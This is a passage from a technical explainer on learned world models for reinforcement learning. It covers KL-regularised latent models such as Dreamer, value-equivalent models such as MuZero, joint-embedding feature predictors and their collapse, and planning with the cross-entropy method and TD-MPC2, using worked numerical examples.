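Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over the posterior. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so

ln p(o) ≥ E_q[ln p(o | z)] − KL[q(z | o) ‖ p(z)].

The first term on the right measures how well the model reconstructs the image from the random part. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p), which measures how far the corrected estimate has moved from the guess and is zero when the two agree. Reversing the signs gives the loss, reconstruction error plus KL, which training sums over all the steps in a sequence. The reward head and the episode-end head add terms like the reconstruction term.

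Suppose z records only whether the dining-room door is open or closed. The prior gives 0.7 to open and 0.3 to closed, and after the camera image the posterior gives 0.9 and 0.1. The KL is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 ≈ 0.12 nats.

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that the image head gives this image a probability of 0.54 if the door is open and 0.14 if it is closed. The reconstruction loss, averaged over the posterior, is 0.75, and adding the KL gives a total of 0.87. An encoder that repeated the prior would have a KL of zero but a reconstruction loss, and therefore a total, of 1.02. An encoder that assigned probability 1 to the door being open would have a KL of 0.36 and a total of 0.97. The total is lowest when the posterior is 0.9 for open and 0.1 for closed, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. Minimising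 the loss therefore trains the encoder to move its estimate away from the prior only as far as the evidence justifies.

The KL term trains the prior towards the posterior, so that the prior's prediction will be nearer 0.9 the next time the memory is in a similar state. It also pulls the posterior towards the prior, which discourages the encoder from storing details that can't be predicted from the memory, such as flickering light on the wallpaper.

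The KL term trains the prior to predict only one step ahead, but a planner relies on predictions many steps ahead. "Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels", the PlaNet paper, introduces an extra loss called latent overshooting that trains the prior on longer predictions. This loss helped several other models, but the final RSSM agent did not need it.

### Keeping the training stable

The KL term trains the prior to match the posterior, but it also pulls the posterior toward the prior. Early in training, when the prior has learned almost nothing, a strong pull on the posterior teaches the encoder to be vague about what it observes. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with KL balancing. Its agent, DreamerV2, computes the KL twice, each time treating one of the two distributions as fixed, and gives a weight of 0.8 to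 training the prior and 0.2 to restraining the posterior. On 55 Atari games, KL balancing gave better results than the standard KL on 44, worse on six and about the same on five.

DreamerV2 also changed the random part of the latent state. PlaNet used 30 numbers drawn from normal distributions. If a door could be either open or closed, a normal distribution centred between the two would give its highest probability to a door that is neither. DreamerV2 uses 32 variables that each take one of 32 discrete values, so a prior can put 0.7 on one value, 0.3 on another and none on anything in between. Gradients can't pass through a discrete draw, so training passes them back as if the network had output its probabilities instead. The discrete version did better on 42 games and worse on eight. Hafner and colleagues say they don't know why, but suggest that discrete variables may be better at representing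 several distinct futures or easier to train, or that a sparse code may generalise better.

DreamerV2 still needed a KL weight of 0.1 for Atari and 1.0 for simulated robots. Three-dimensional scenes contain a lot of detail that doesn't affect control, so they need a stronger KL penalty to keep the latent state predictable than a game with a static background, where a few pixels may decide the outcome. DreamerV3, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses the same settings on more than 150 tasks. It weights the KL by 1 when training the prior and by 0.1 when regularizing the posterior, and uses free bits, which replace each KL term with max(1, KL).

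In the door example the KL is 0.12 nats, below the one-nat threshold, so the loss records a constant 1. The KL term therefore has no effect on the prior or the posterior at this step, and only the reconstruction and reward terms train the model. This keeps the model from making the latent state easy to predict by storing almost nothing in it. DreamerV3 applies the threshold to the total KL over all latent variables, though, so if the rest of the latent state already brings the total above one nat, the door's 0.12 counts in full. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes the original version of free bits as setting a separate minimum for each dimension, which guarantees that no dimension stops carrying information, whereas DreamerV3's version does not guarantee this.

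DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every prediction to keep the KL finite. Without this, the KL would be infinite if the prior gave a closed door a probability of zero and the door turned out to be closed. With two possible values, neither probability can fall below 0.005, so the KL can't exceed about 5.3 nats.

The remaining techniques deal with differences in scale. A robot's sensor readings may be a thousand times larger in one environment than in another, and the large ones would dominate a loss based on squared errors. DreamerV3 transforms these readings with the function symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and turns 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9. When rewards are random, predicting a single value on this scale can misestimate their average. If a reward is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the best single prediction on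 the symlog scale converts back to about 9, although the true average is 50. The reward head therefore predicts a probability for each of a range of values, spaced more widely as they grow, and takes the average on the original scale.

Hafner and colleagues removed these devices one at a time on 14 tasks and found that each helped on average, with the KL terms helping most. Each device made a large difference on some tasks and almost none on others, as one would expect of safeguards meant for different kinds of environment.

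Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, argue that KL balancing can cause the random part of the latent state to stop carrying information in environments where chance plays a large role. They adapted DreamerV3 to two-player games with hidden information and demonstrated the failure on Leduc, a simplified form of poker. They offer no remedy. DreamerV2's designers tested KL balancing on Atari games, which involve much less chance than a card game, so their results don't rule out this failure.

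### What the builder has to choose

The published settings are a reasonable starting point for a new model.

| | PlaNet | DreamerV2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random part | 30 Gaussian numbers | 32 variables, 32 values each | discrete variables, 16 to 96 values each |
| KL weight, prior / posterior | equal | 0.8 / 0.2, scaled by 0.1 or 1.0 | 1 / 0.1 |
| Free nats per step | 3 | none | 1 |
| Training batch | 50 sequences of 50 steps | 50 sequences of 50 steps | 16 sequences of 64 steps |

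The training data matter at least as much as the settings. Random driving was enough for the racing game because a car driven at random still encounters most of what a track contains, but a robot moving at random in a hallway may never reach the kitchen. PlaNet starts with five episodes of random actions, then adds an episode after every 100 training updates, choosing its actions by planning with the current model. A version that collected only random episodes did worse on all six tasks and failed to learn three of them.

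Sequence length determines how far back the training signal reaches. In the version of *Minecraft* that DreamerV3 plays, the agent acts 20 times a second, so a 64-step training sequence covers 3.2 seconds. The model's memory can hold information for longer, and DreamerV3 saves latent states so that a sequence from the middle of an episode doesn't begin with a blank memory. But the loss doesn't directly train the model to remember a door it saw a minute ago. Longer sequences take more computation, and recurrent networks are hard to train on them.

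Performance is less sensitive to the size of the latent state, because the KL term, rather than the number of variables, limits how much the model stores. On simulated control tasks, DreamerV3 performed as well with 12 million parameters as with 200 million. In two more complex game environments, larger models scored higher and needed less experience.

The weight on reconstruction is harder to set. An image contributes thousands of errors to the loss at each step and the reward contributes one, so images largely determine what the latent state contains. In DreamerV2, preventing the image errors from shaping the latent state lowered performance on 51 of the 55 games, while preventing the reward errors from doing so lowered it on 22 and raised it on 15. *HarmonyDream* (2023) adjusts the weights during training to keep the loss terms on a similar scale. Adding this to DreamerV3 improved results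 on simulated robot manipulation and, by a wide margin, in *Minecraft*.

### Signs of trouble

A model can be bad even when its loss is falling, so developers also check its predictions. Reconstructions made with the posterior test only the encoder and the image head, because the posterior is computed from the image itself. Hafner and colleagues show a better test for DreamerV3, in which the model receives five images and a sequence of actions, then predicts the next 45 frames without any further images.

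Blurred frames in such a rollout often mean that the model is averaging over several futures. PlaNet's image head assumes a Gaussian distribution with fixed spread around each pixel, so the reconstruction term is a squared error, and predicting the average minimises it. If a pixel is white when the door is open and black when it is closed, and the door is open with probability 0.7, the best single prediction is light grey. The rollout then shows a faint blend of an open and a closed door. If the random part is working, each rollout draws one possibility and shows a sharp door, which is open in about seven rollouts out of ten.

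In posterior collapse, the random part of the latent state carries no information, so the corrected estimate matches the guess whatever the image contains. *λ-VAE* (2026) lists the usual symptoms in autoencoders as a KL near zero in each dimension and few dimensions in use. In a healthy model, the KL typically settles above zero. Anyone using DreamerV3's free bits has to record the KL before clipping, because the clipped loss is 1 even if the true value is zero. A low KL isn't always a fault, because observations have little to correct in an environment without chance or hidden objects.

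Chance events with known probabilities allow a sharper check for collapse. If a game has just dealt one of six equally likely cards, a good prior gives each card a probability of one in six and a good posterior is certain which card was dealt, so the KL should be about ln 6, or 1.8 nats. A value well below that suggests collapse. Another check is to draw the random part of the state repeatedly from the prior and see whether the predictions change. If they don't, the model is ignoring the random part. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) does this and confirms that the predicted movements differ while remaining anatomically possible.

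Small objects can vanish from a model's reconstructions even when the rest of the picture is sharp. A ball that covers four pixels of a 64 × 64 image makes up about 0.1% of it, so a model can leave the ball out and still have a very low reconstruction loss. DreamerV2 did badly on the game *Video Pinball*, and its designers suspect this was because the ball occupies a single pixel. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, found balls that disappeared, reversed direction for no reason or came off the paddle wrongly in models from five different agents, including DreamerV3. They used a segmentation network to find the ball in each recorded frame and added a second reconstruction loss for that region. They then trained new policies entirely on images from the repaired models. With DreamerV3's model, the average score rose from −19.2 to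 −13.4, where −21 is the worst possible score and 21 the best. Three of the other models also improved. The fifth, STORM, stayed at −21, apparently because its main fault was a poor response to the player's actions, which the extra loss would not fix. The method also requires someone to know in advance that the ball matters.

A reconstruction loss can leave a ball out of the latent state while keeping the wallpaper, even when only the ball matters to the task. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that reconstruction encourages the latent state to keep irrelevant visual content, which makes agents less robust when the background changes, and *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) describes the same effect when the camera images are corrupted. A stronger KL term removes some of this content, but it also penalizes information the task requires.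 Some designers have therefore dropped the image head, as in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which trains a Dreamer agent to predict features of the image instead of the image itself.

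## Predicting features or values instead of images

The argument against predicting images is that the latent state has limited capacity, and any part of it that records the wallpaper can't also record the door. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a model that predicts pixels may use its capacity on texture and lighting. Zhu makes the more general point that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, as a mathematical model of the atmosphere does for weather forecasting.

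Designers have responded to this objection in two ways. Some train the model to predict only rewards and values, the quantities that decisions depend on. Others train it to predict features that a network computes from the next image, and these features can leave out the wallpaper.

### Value equivalence

An agent that plans with a value function needs its model for one calculation:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

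Here the policy π chooses the action A, the model supplies the reward r and the distribution of the next state S′, v assigns a value to each state, and γ shrinks later rewards. T_π is called the Bellman operator. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if the Bellman operator gives the same result with both models for every policy and function in the sets. An agent that uses only those policies and functions loses nothing by choosing the simpler model.

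Suppose the robot pushes the dining-room door. It stays in the hall, worth 0.5, with probability 0.2, and enters the dining room, worth 0.9, with probability 0.8. The lamp in the dining room is equally likely to be on or off. Ignoring the discount and the penalty for taking a step, the push is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. A model in which the lamp is always on also gives 0.82, as does a smaller model with no lamp. All of these models are equivalent for a trip to the kitchen.

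Now suppose the robot is asked to make sure the dining-room lamp is off. A dark dining room is worth 1, because the job is done, and a lit one is worth 0.9, because the robot still has to reach the switch. The push is now worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The model with the permanently lit lamp still gives 0.82, and the model without a lamp can't represent the task. The robot has to return to its recordings, if it kept them, and learn about the lamp from the beginning.

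The more tasks an agent has, the less its model can leave out. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition function has 1,900 free probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model must be value equivalent for one policy per action and ten linearly independent value functions, at most 1,000 of these remain free. With twenty such functions, only the true model meets the requirement. Letcher and colleagues needed a similar number of goals to recover a model from an agent's values. The saving therefore depends on the agent having few tasks, whereas a general intelligence would have many.

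A specialised agent's model can leave out a great deal. Models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible without regard to how the agent will use the model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) observes that such a model may represent irrelevant aspects of the environment. Grimm and colleagues show that when a model is too small to fit everything, maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model of the same size. They compared maximum likelihood with training for value equivalence, using recordings of random actions in a small maze, a simple catching game and a pole-balancing task. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies, and in the maze and the catching game its advantage was greatest when the model was most restricted. Some of these tests used the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which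 an agent in a new environment would not have, but the advantage largely held with functions that the agent itself could represent.

### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model from rewards, values and policy targets alone. One part of its network turns the observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an action and outputs the next hidden state and a reward. A third outputs a policy and a value for any hidden state.

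Training starts from a recorded stretch of play. MuZero encodes the first observation, then runs its model forward through the actions that the agent actually took, without using any later observation. At each step the loss compares the model's outputs with three targets:

- The reward target is the reward that the agent received.
- The value target is the final result in a board game, or the rewards of the next few steps plus a later value estimate in an Atari game.
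- The policy target comes from MuZero's search, which explores possible continuations inside the model before each move. It is the share of the search that went to each action.

MuZero's training loss has no term that compares its hidden state with the board, so the agent can, in the paper's words, "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero set a new best result on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, and in Go, chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero, which had been given the rules.

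Grimm and colleagues conjecture that MuZero's training approximates value equivalence. They suggest MuZero did better than earlier systems of this kind because its loss covers many policies and functions. In a board game, MuZero's search provides a useful target at every move, although the only reward comes at the end.

TD-MPC2, which *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes as a reward-driven implicit world model, also learns without reconstructing images. Robot recordings often contain no rewards, which leaves such a model little to learn from. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained TD-MPC2 on recordings without rewards, and it failed all 50 attempts at each of four tasks.

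### Predicting features, and how it collapses

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) needs no rewards. An encoder turns each image o into a latent state, and a predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and the action a. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the encoding of the image that followed:

L = ‖pred(enc(o_t), a_t) − enc(o_{t+1})‖².

When a model predicts learned features, its encoder lowers the loss by leaving out details that can't be predicted, such as light flickering on wallpaper. A model that predicts images can't do this, because the flicker remains in the recorded images it is trained to predict.

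The predicted and target latent vectors both depend on the encoder. Suppose the encoder maps every image to the same vector c, and the predictor outputs c whatever the action. The loss is then ‖c − c‖² = 0, the lowest possible value, but the latent state is the same whether a door is open or shut. Researchers call this collapse. A milder version can happen without the encoder losing any information. Halving every latent number divides the loss by four, although the model has learned nothing.

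The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to the model's quality. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that planning success depended much more on whether an action could be recovered from the change it caused in the latent state.

### Preventing collapse

**A slowly updated target.** I-JEPA for images and the V-JEPA models for video compute the target enc(o_{t+1}) with a second copy of the encoder. After each training step, the copy moves a small fraction of the way, say 1%, towards the current encoder. No gradient passes through the copy, so the encoder can't lower the loss by moving the target in the same step. This makes collapse hard to reach but doesn't rule it out, because a constant encoder would still have zero loss. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the method is poorly understood in theory, since in general it doesn't minimise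 any well-defined objective. It is best known for learning from images and video without actions, so it has no score on the control tasks below.

**Variance and covariance penalties.** *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PLDM, short for planning with a latent dynamics model, which adds penalties that discourage the encoder from collapsing. The variance penalty for each latent number is max(0, γ − σ), where σ is the number's standard deviation over a batch of recordings and γ here is a target spread. A constant encoder has σ = 0, so its penalty is γ for every number. An encoder could avoid this penalty by copying one useful number into every position, so a second penalty adds up the squared covariances between different positions.

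An encoder can still satisfy both penalties by encoding only the wallpaper. Wallpaper differs between houses, so the latent numbers have a large spread, and it stays the same throughout a trip, so it is perfectly predictable. PLDM therefore also penalises low variance over time within each recording. An inverse-dynamics term trains a small network to recover the action from two consecutive latent states, which is impossible if those states encode only wallpaper.

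Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five model-free methods on the same reward-free recordings. In the first test, a dot had to move between two rooms through a door. With 3 million steps of good data, PLDM reached the goal in 80% of trials, and the model-free methods in 86% to 100%. When no recording passed through the door, PLDM fell to 34% and four of the model-free methods to between 8% and 26%. The fifth, HILP, which learns a latent space where distance reflects the number of steps between two places, stayed at 100%.

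All six methods could reach 100% success when the maze layout stayed the same, but after training on random movements in as few as five mazes, only PLDM reliably solved mazes with new layouts. Sobal and colleagues also reversed the sign of PLDM's planning objective so that the agent fled from a pursuer instead of approaching a goal. Without retraining, PLDM escaped more often than HILP, the only other method that could attempt the task.

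The comparison by Sobal and colleagues comes close to a fair test of model-based learning, since every method had the same experience and some of the tasks were new. The model helped when the surroundings changed but was a disadvantage when good data were plentiful and nothing changed. The environments were simple, and Sobal and colleagues don't know whether the findings extend to physical robots. Planning was also slow, taking 13.4 seconds per episode compared with 0.12 seconds for a model-free policy.

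**A frozen encoder.** DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues, avoids collapse by not training the encoder. It takes its features from DINOv2, an image network pretrained on about 142 million images, and trains only the predictor, so the features can't collapse to a constant. The drawback is a large latent state. Each image becomes 196 patches of 384 numbers, or 75,264 numbers in all, compared with 230 in PlaNet.

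The training recordings included 2,000 random trips in a maze, 1,920 in a pair of rooms, and 3,000 recordings of a simulated two-jointed arm. For Push-T, in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, the researchers replayed 18,500 expert recordings with added noise. At test time, DINO-WM received an image of the goal and searched for actions whose predicted features ended close to the goal's features. It succeeded in 98% of trials in the maze, 96% in the rooms, 92% with the arm, and 90% on Push-T. Success on Push-T rose from 8% with 200 recordings to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with all 18,500.

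A pretrained encoder doesn't guarantee good features. Success on Push-T fell to 44% when Zhou and colleagues replaced DINOv2's patch features with its single summary vector, and to 20% when they used a network pretrained to classify photographs. They attribute this to the loss of spatial detail. DINO-WM succeeded more often with moved walls (82%) than with blocks of unfamiliar shapes (34%).

**A Gaussian penalty.** LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues published in March 2026, trains its encoder from scratch and has only two terms in its loss, the prediction error and a penalty called SIGReg. The penalty pushes the latent states towards an isotropic Gaussian, in which every number follows an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions would be impractical. SIGReg instead projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions, which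 gives a list of single numbers h for each direction, and measures how far each list is from a normal distribution:

T = ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt.

Here φ(t) is the average of e^(ith) over the list, and w(t) is a weighting function. If the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold. If the encoder has collapsed, every h is the same and φ(t) has size 1 at every t, but e^(−t²/2) is 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2, so the penalty can't be zero.

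SIGReg is stricter than PLDM's penalties. For example, a latent state might be a single number that is 1 for half the images and −1 for the rest. Its standard deviation is 1, so it satisfies a variance penalty with a target of 1, although it distinguishes only two situations. SIGReg penalises it because its values don't follow a normal distribution. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) treats variance and covariance penalties as a special case that matches only the distribution's moments.

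LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. On Push-T, with 20,000 expert recordings, it succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. The other three tasks used 10,000 recordings each. LeWorldModel also did better than both models on the two-jointed arm task, but DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel when a simulated robot arm had to move a cube. DINO-WM and PLDM both did better than LeWorldModel on the two-room task, the simplest of the four.

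Maes and colleagues suspect that the two-room task is too simple for the penalty. Two numbers describe the dot's position, which makes it hard to fill 192 Gaussian dimensions. But linear probes recovered the position as accurately from LeWorldModel's latent state as from PLDM's, so the problem is in how the latent states are arranged, in the predictor or in the planner, rather than in missing information.

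LeWorldModel's lead over PLDM on Push-T also calls for some caution. It came from a planner that samples action sequences, and with a gradient-based planner the scores were 84% and 80%. PLDM has six weights to tune. Maes and colleagues searched 256 settings on Push-T and used the best one for every task, whereas PLDM's designers had tuned the weights for each environment. LeWorldModel has only one weight that matters, and success on Push-T stayed above 80% as it varied from 0.01 to 0.2. For a developer with a new environment, easier tuning may matter more than a few percentage points of success.

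But one penalty may not be enough when the surroundings vary. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) reports that action-conditioned models in randomised environments need more loss terms, whether they use SIGReg or the variance and covariance penalties. The wallpaper problem would explain this, since features that only identify the house could follow a normal distribution and still be perfectly predictable. The four LeWorldModel tasks apparently keep the same layout throughout, so they don't test for this problem.

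### Comparing the families

| Model predicts | What it keeps | How it fails | What it costs | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (Dreamer) | whatever fills many pixels | loses small objects, keeps wallpaper | an image decoder during training | decode any rollout |
| Rewards and values (MuZero) | whatever affected past rewards | lacks what a new task needs | rewards in the data | compare predicted rewards and values with real ones |
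| Learned features (PLDM, LeWorldModel) | whatever changes predictably | collapses, or omits unpredictable facts | data that cover the environment | train a decoder afterwards |
| Frozen features (DINO-WM) | whatever the pretrained encoder captures | can't learn details the encoder misses | a large latent state, 53 seconds to plan | train a decoder afterwards |

Planning with LeWorldModel takes less than a second and is up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, mainly because it represents each image as one vector instead of 196. However, as *AnyGoal* (2026) notes, LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor are trained on the same recordings. An object that never appears in them is new to both, whereas the 142 million images used to train DINOv2, DINO-WM's encoder, probably include something similar.

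Feature prediction can handle unpredictable events badly, and published tests have hardly examined this weakness. Sobal and colleagues considered only deterministic environments. If a robot can't know in advance whether a door is open, an encoder that ignores the door has a lower prediction error than one that records it. Training to reduce this error therefore pushes the encoder to discard the door, as it discards flickering light, even though the door affects the robot's route. If the encoder does record the door, a predictor that outputs a single vector will average the open and closed cases, just as an image predictor produces a blur by averaging possible images. An image model with a random latent variable handles this better, because it has to reconstruct the door once the camera shows it.

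### Reconstruction on equal terms

Zhou and colleagues trained three other world models without rewards, on the same recordings as DINO-WM, and planned with each. DreamerV3 and IRIS learn by reconstructing images. The figures are success rates in percent.

| | Maze | Two rooms | Two-jointed arm | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |
| IRIS | 74 | 4 | 18 | 32 |
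| TD-MPC2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison was not quite equal, because DINO-WM benefited from DINOv2's pretraining, while DreamerV3 was used without the rewards and imagination training it was designed around. DreamerV3 still matched DINO-WM in the two navigation tasks.

The closest thing to a controlled test is to add a reconstruction loss to a feature model and change nothing else. When Zhou and colleagues did this with DINO-WM, its success rate on Push-T fell from 92% to 80%. Maes and colleagues did the same with LeWorldModel in 2026, and its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that the extra loss makes the model encode visual details that don't matter for control. Both results come from this one task, and LeWorldModel's success rate with reconstruction had a standard deviation of 7.5 points across three training runs. Push-T also has a plain background, so it is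 a weak test of whether reconstruction wastes capacity on the background.

DreamerV2 did worse on most Atari games when errors in reconstructing images no longer shaped its latent state, which seems to point the other way. But that test put no other target in place of the images, so the latent state depended mainly on the reward. LeWorldModel has no decoder either, but it still has to predict its own features. The two findings are compatible if a model needs some rich target to learn from and images are one of several that would work.

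Another advantage of images is that developers can look at them. A developer watching a decoded rollout of Pong can see the ball vanish, which nobody would notice in a list of 192 numbers. Wang and colleagues warn that a compact latent model may control a robot well while hiding the physical structure that people need to inspect in safety-critical uses.

A feature model can recover much of this advantage if its developers train a decoder afterwards without letting the decoder's errors change the model. Zhou and colleagues did this on Push-T, and the decoded predictions were closer to the real images than those of a video generator trained on the task. Maes and colleagues' decoder showed that LeWorldModel predicted the cube's movement correctly but lost the angle of the gripper over longer rollouts. They also probed all three feature models and found that none kept much information about how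 the cube was turned. The same check is harder to interpret for MuZero. If a decoder can't draw part of the board from the hidden state, the cause may be a fault, or that part may never have affected the value.

Developers can also test a feature model without a decoder by measuring its surprise, the gap between the predicted and the actual next features. LeWorldModel's surprise rose sharply when the researchers moved an object to a random place partway through a recording. When they changed an object's colour instead, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This weaker response to colour doesn't matter if the robot only has to push the object, but it could matter if the robot has to pick out a red one.

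## Choosing actions with a learned model

A trained world model can predict what happens if a robot turns left, but the robot still needs a way to choose whether to turn. An agent can choose actions by planning each time it has to act, or by training a policy in imagination beforehand. PlaNet plans, the Dreamer agents train in imagination, and several recent systems combine the two.

### The cross-entropy method

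A planner can't try every action sequence. With only three possible moves, a 12-step plan has 531,441 versions, and most robots choose from a continuous range of speeds and angles. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein published in the late 1990s, samples sequences instead. It keeps a normal distribution for each action in the plan and repeats four steps:

1. Draw candidate action sequences from the distributions.
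2. Run the model forward through each candidate and add up the predicted rewards or costs.
3. Keep the best few candidates, known as the elites.
4. Reset the mean and spread of each distribution to match the elites.

Suppose the robot stands in a corridor one metre short of the kitchen door and plans two moves. Each action is a distance in metres, negative for reversing, and the model predicts that the robot travels exactly the commanded distance. The cost of a sequence is the sum of the distances left after each move, which favours arriving early. The distributions for both moves start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The planner draws five candidate sequences per round and keeps two.

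| Round | Moves | Predicted positions | Cost | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.9 | yes |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.8 | 1.1 | yes |
| 1 | 0.6, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.0 | 1.4 | |
| 1 | −0.4, 0.3 | −0.4, −0.1 | 2.5 | |
| 1 | −0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.5 | 2.7 | |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, 1.1 | 0.9 | |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5 | 1.2 | |
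| 2 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.6 | 1.3 | |

The elites of round 1 have mean moves of 0.3 and 0.4, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, and the planner draws round 2 from these distributions. The elites of round 2 have means of 0.6 and 0.3, and both standard deviations are 0.1. The initial mean plan, which was to stay put, had a cost of 2.0. The cost of the mean plan fell to 1.0 after one round and 0.5 after two.

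The best plan is to move one metre and then stop, which has a cost of 0. The planner may now never find it, because a first move of 1.0 lies four standard deviations from the mean. Drawing far more candidates makes this premature narrowing less likely, and some planners also set a minimum spread. The mean plan is also slightly worse than the best candidate sampled, which had a cost of 0.4. PlaNet still returns the mean, whereas some newer planners return the plan that scored best.

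PlaNet's model has a random part, so the same actions can lead to different rollouts. Hafner and colleagues found it sufficient to run each candidate action sequence once and use the remaining computation to try more sequences.

### Model-predictive control

PlaNet executes only the first action of its plan, takes a new camera image and plans again, a procedure called model-predictive control. If the robot's wheels slip and a planned 0.6-metre move covers only 0.5 metres, the next plan starts from 0.5 metres, and the mistake doesn't carry over into later moves. PlaNet also restarts each search from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that it doesn't get stuck near a mediocre plan.

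Replanning corrects errors, but it doesn't help an agent whose plans are too short. Suppose the kitchen is ten metres away and the only reward comes on arrival. A plan of 12 quarter-metre steps covers three metres at most, so every candidate plan has the same predicted reward and the planner can't tell which direction is better. Longer plans take more computation and rely more on predictions that the model has made from its own earlier predictions.

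### Short plans with a learned value: TD-MPC2

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, avoid long plans by adding a learned value at the end of a short one. For a plan of three steps, the score is

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + γ³Q(z_3, a_3),

where the model predicts the rewards r and the latent state z_3, γ is the discount, and Q estimates the total future reward after taking action a_3 in that state. Say the robot can go left or right at a junction, and either way loses 0.03 over the next three steps. The rewards alone give a tie. If Q is 0.62 at the end of the left-hand plan and 0.55 at the end of the right-hand one, the robot goes left, although neither plan comes anywhere near the kitchen.

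TD-MPC2 learns its encoder, latent dynamics, rewards and values together, and also trains a policy network. For each decision, the planner refines its distributions over six rounds, considering 512 action sequences in each round, 24 of them from the policy. It gives better-scoring elites more weight instead of averaging them equally, a variant known as model predictive path integral control. It starts from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. The planner predicts about 9,200 steps per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet.

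Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks from four benchmarks, using the same settings for all of them. The tasks included making a dog with 38 controls run and twirling a pen with a realistic model of a human hand. Overall, on each benchmark, TD-MPC2 learned faster and scored higher than DreamerV3, the original TD-MPC and SAC, a strong model-free method. On the hardest object-handling task, picking up any of 74 objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn it with the same amount of experience. However, most of these tasks gave the agent exact readings of joints and objects. On ten tasks with camera images, TD-MPC2 only matched DreamerV3 and the best model-free method.

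The researchers then trained single agents on 80 tasks at once, using 545 million steps recorded from 240 agents that had each learned one task. The recorded behaviour ranged from random to expert. The score averages success rates and rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Parameters (millions) | Score | Training time on one GPU (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 4.2 |
| 19 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
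| 48 | 68.0 | 12 |
| 317 | 70.6 | 33 |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that performance had not levelled off at 317 million parameters. The table gives only weak support for this, since the last increase in size made the model more than six times larger and added 2.6 points. They also fine-tuned a 19-million-parameter agent, trained on 70 tasks, for 20,000 steps on each of ten new tasks. It did about twice as well as an agent trained from scratch, though the benefit varied a lot between tasks. For each new task, the researchers picked a similar old task by hand as the starting point. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) gives models of this kind a harder test, in which they have to learn all ten new tasks together without losing the original 70.

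When an agent learns only from recordings, its planner may favour action sequences that the model wrongly scores well. TD-MPC2 has several value networks, and when their estimates for a sequence differ, the data probably cover it poorly. A small penalty on sequences with differing estimates raised the 80-task score from 56.5 to 62.0, but a penalty ten times larger lowered it to 44.1.

Much of TD-MPC2's performance may come from its learned value function, Q. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested the 317-million-parameter model on 30 tasks and found no correlation between the reward it earned and the accuracy of its 30-step rollouts (rank correlation −0.11). On most of the tasks with a walking figure, the agent earned nearly the maximum reward although its long rollouts were close to useless. An agent that looks three steps ahead and relies on Q for the rest doesn't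 need good 30-step predictions, so high scores from TD-MPC2 are poor evidence that its model has learned how a body moves.

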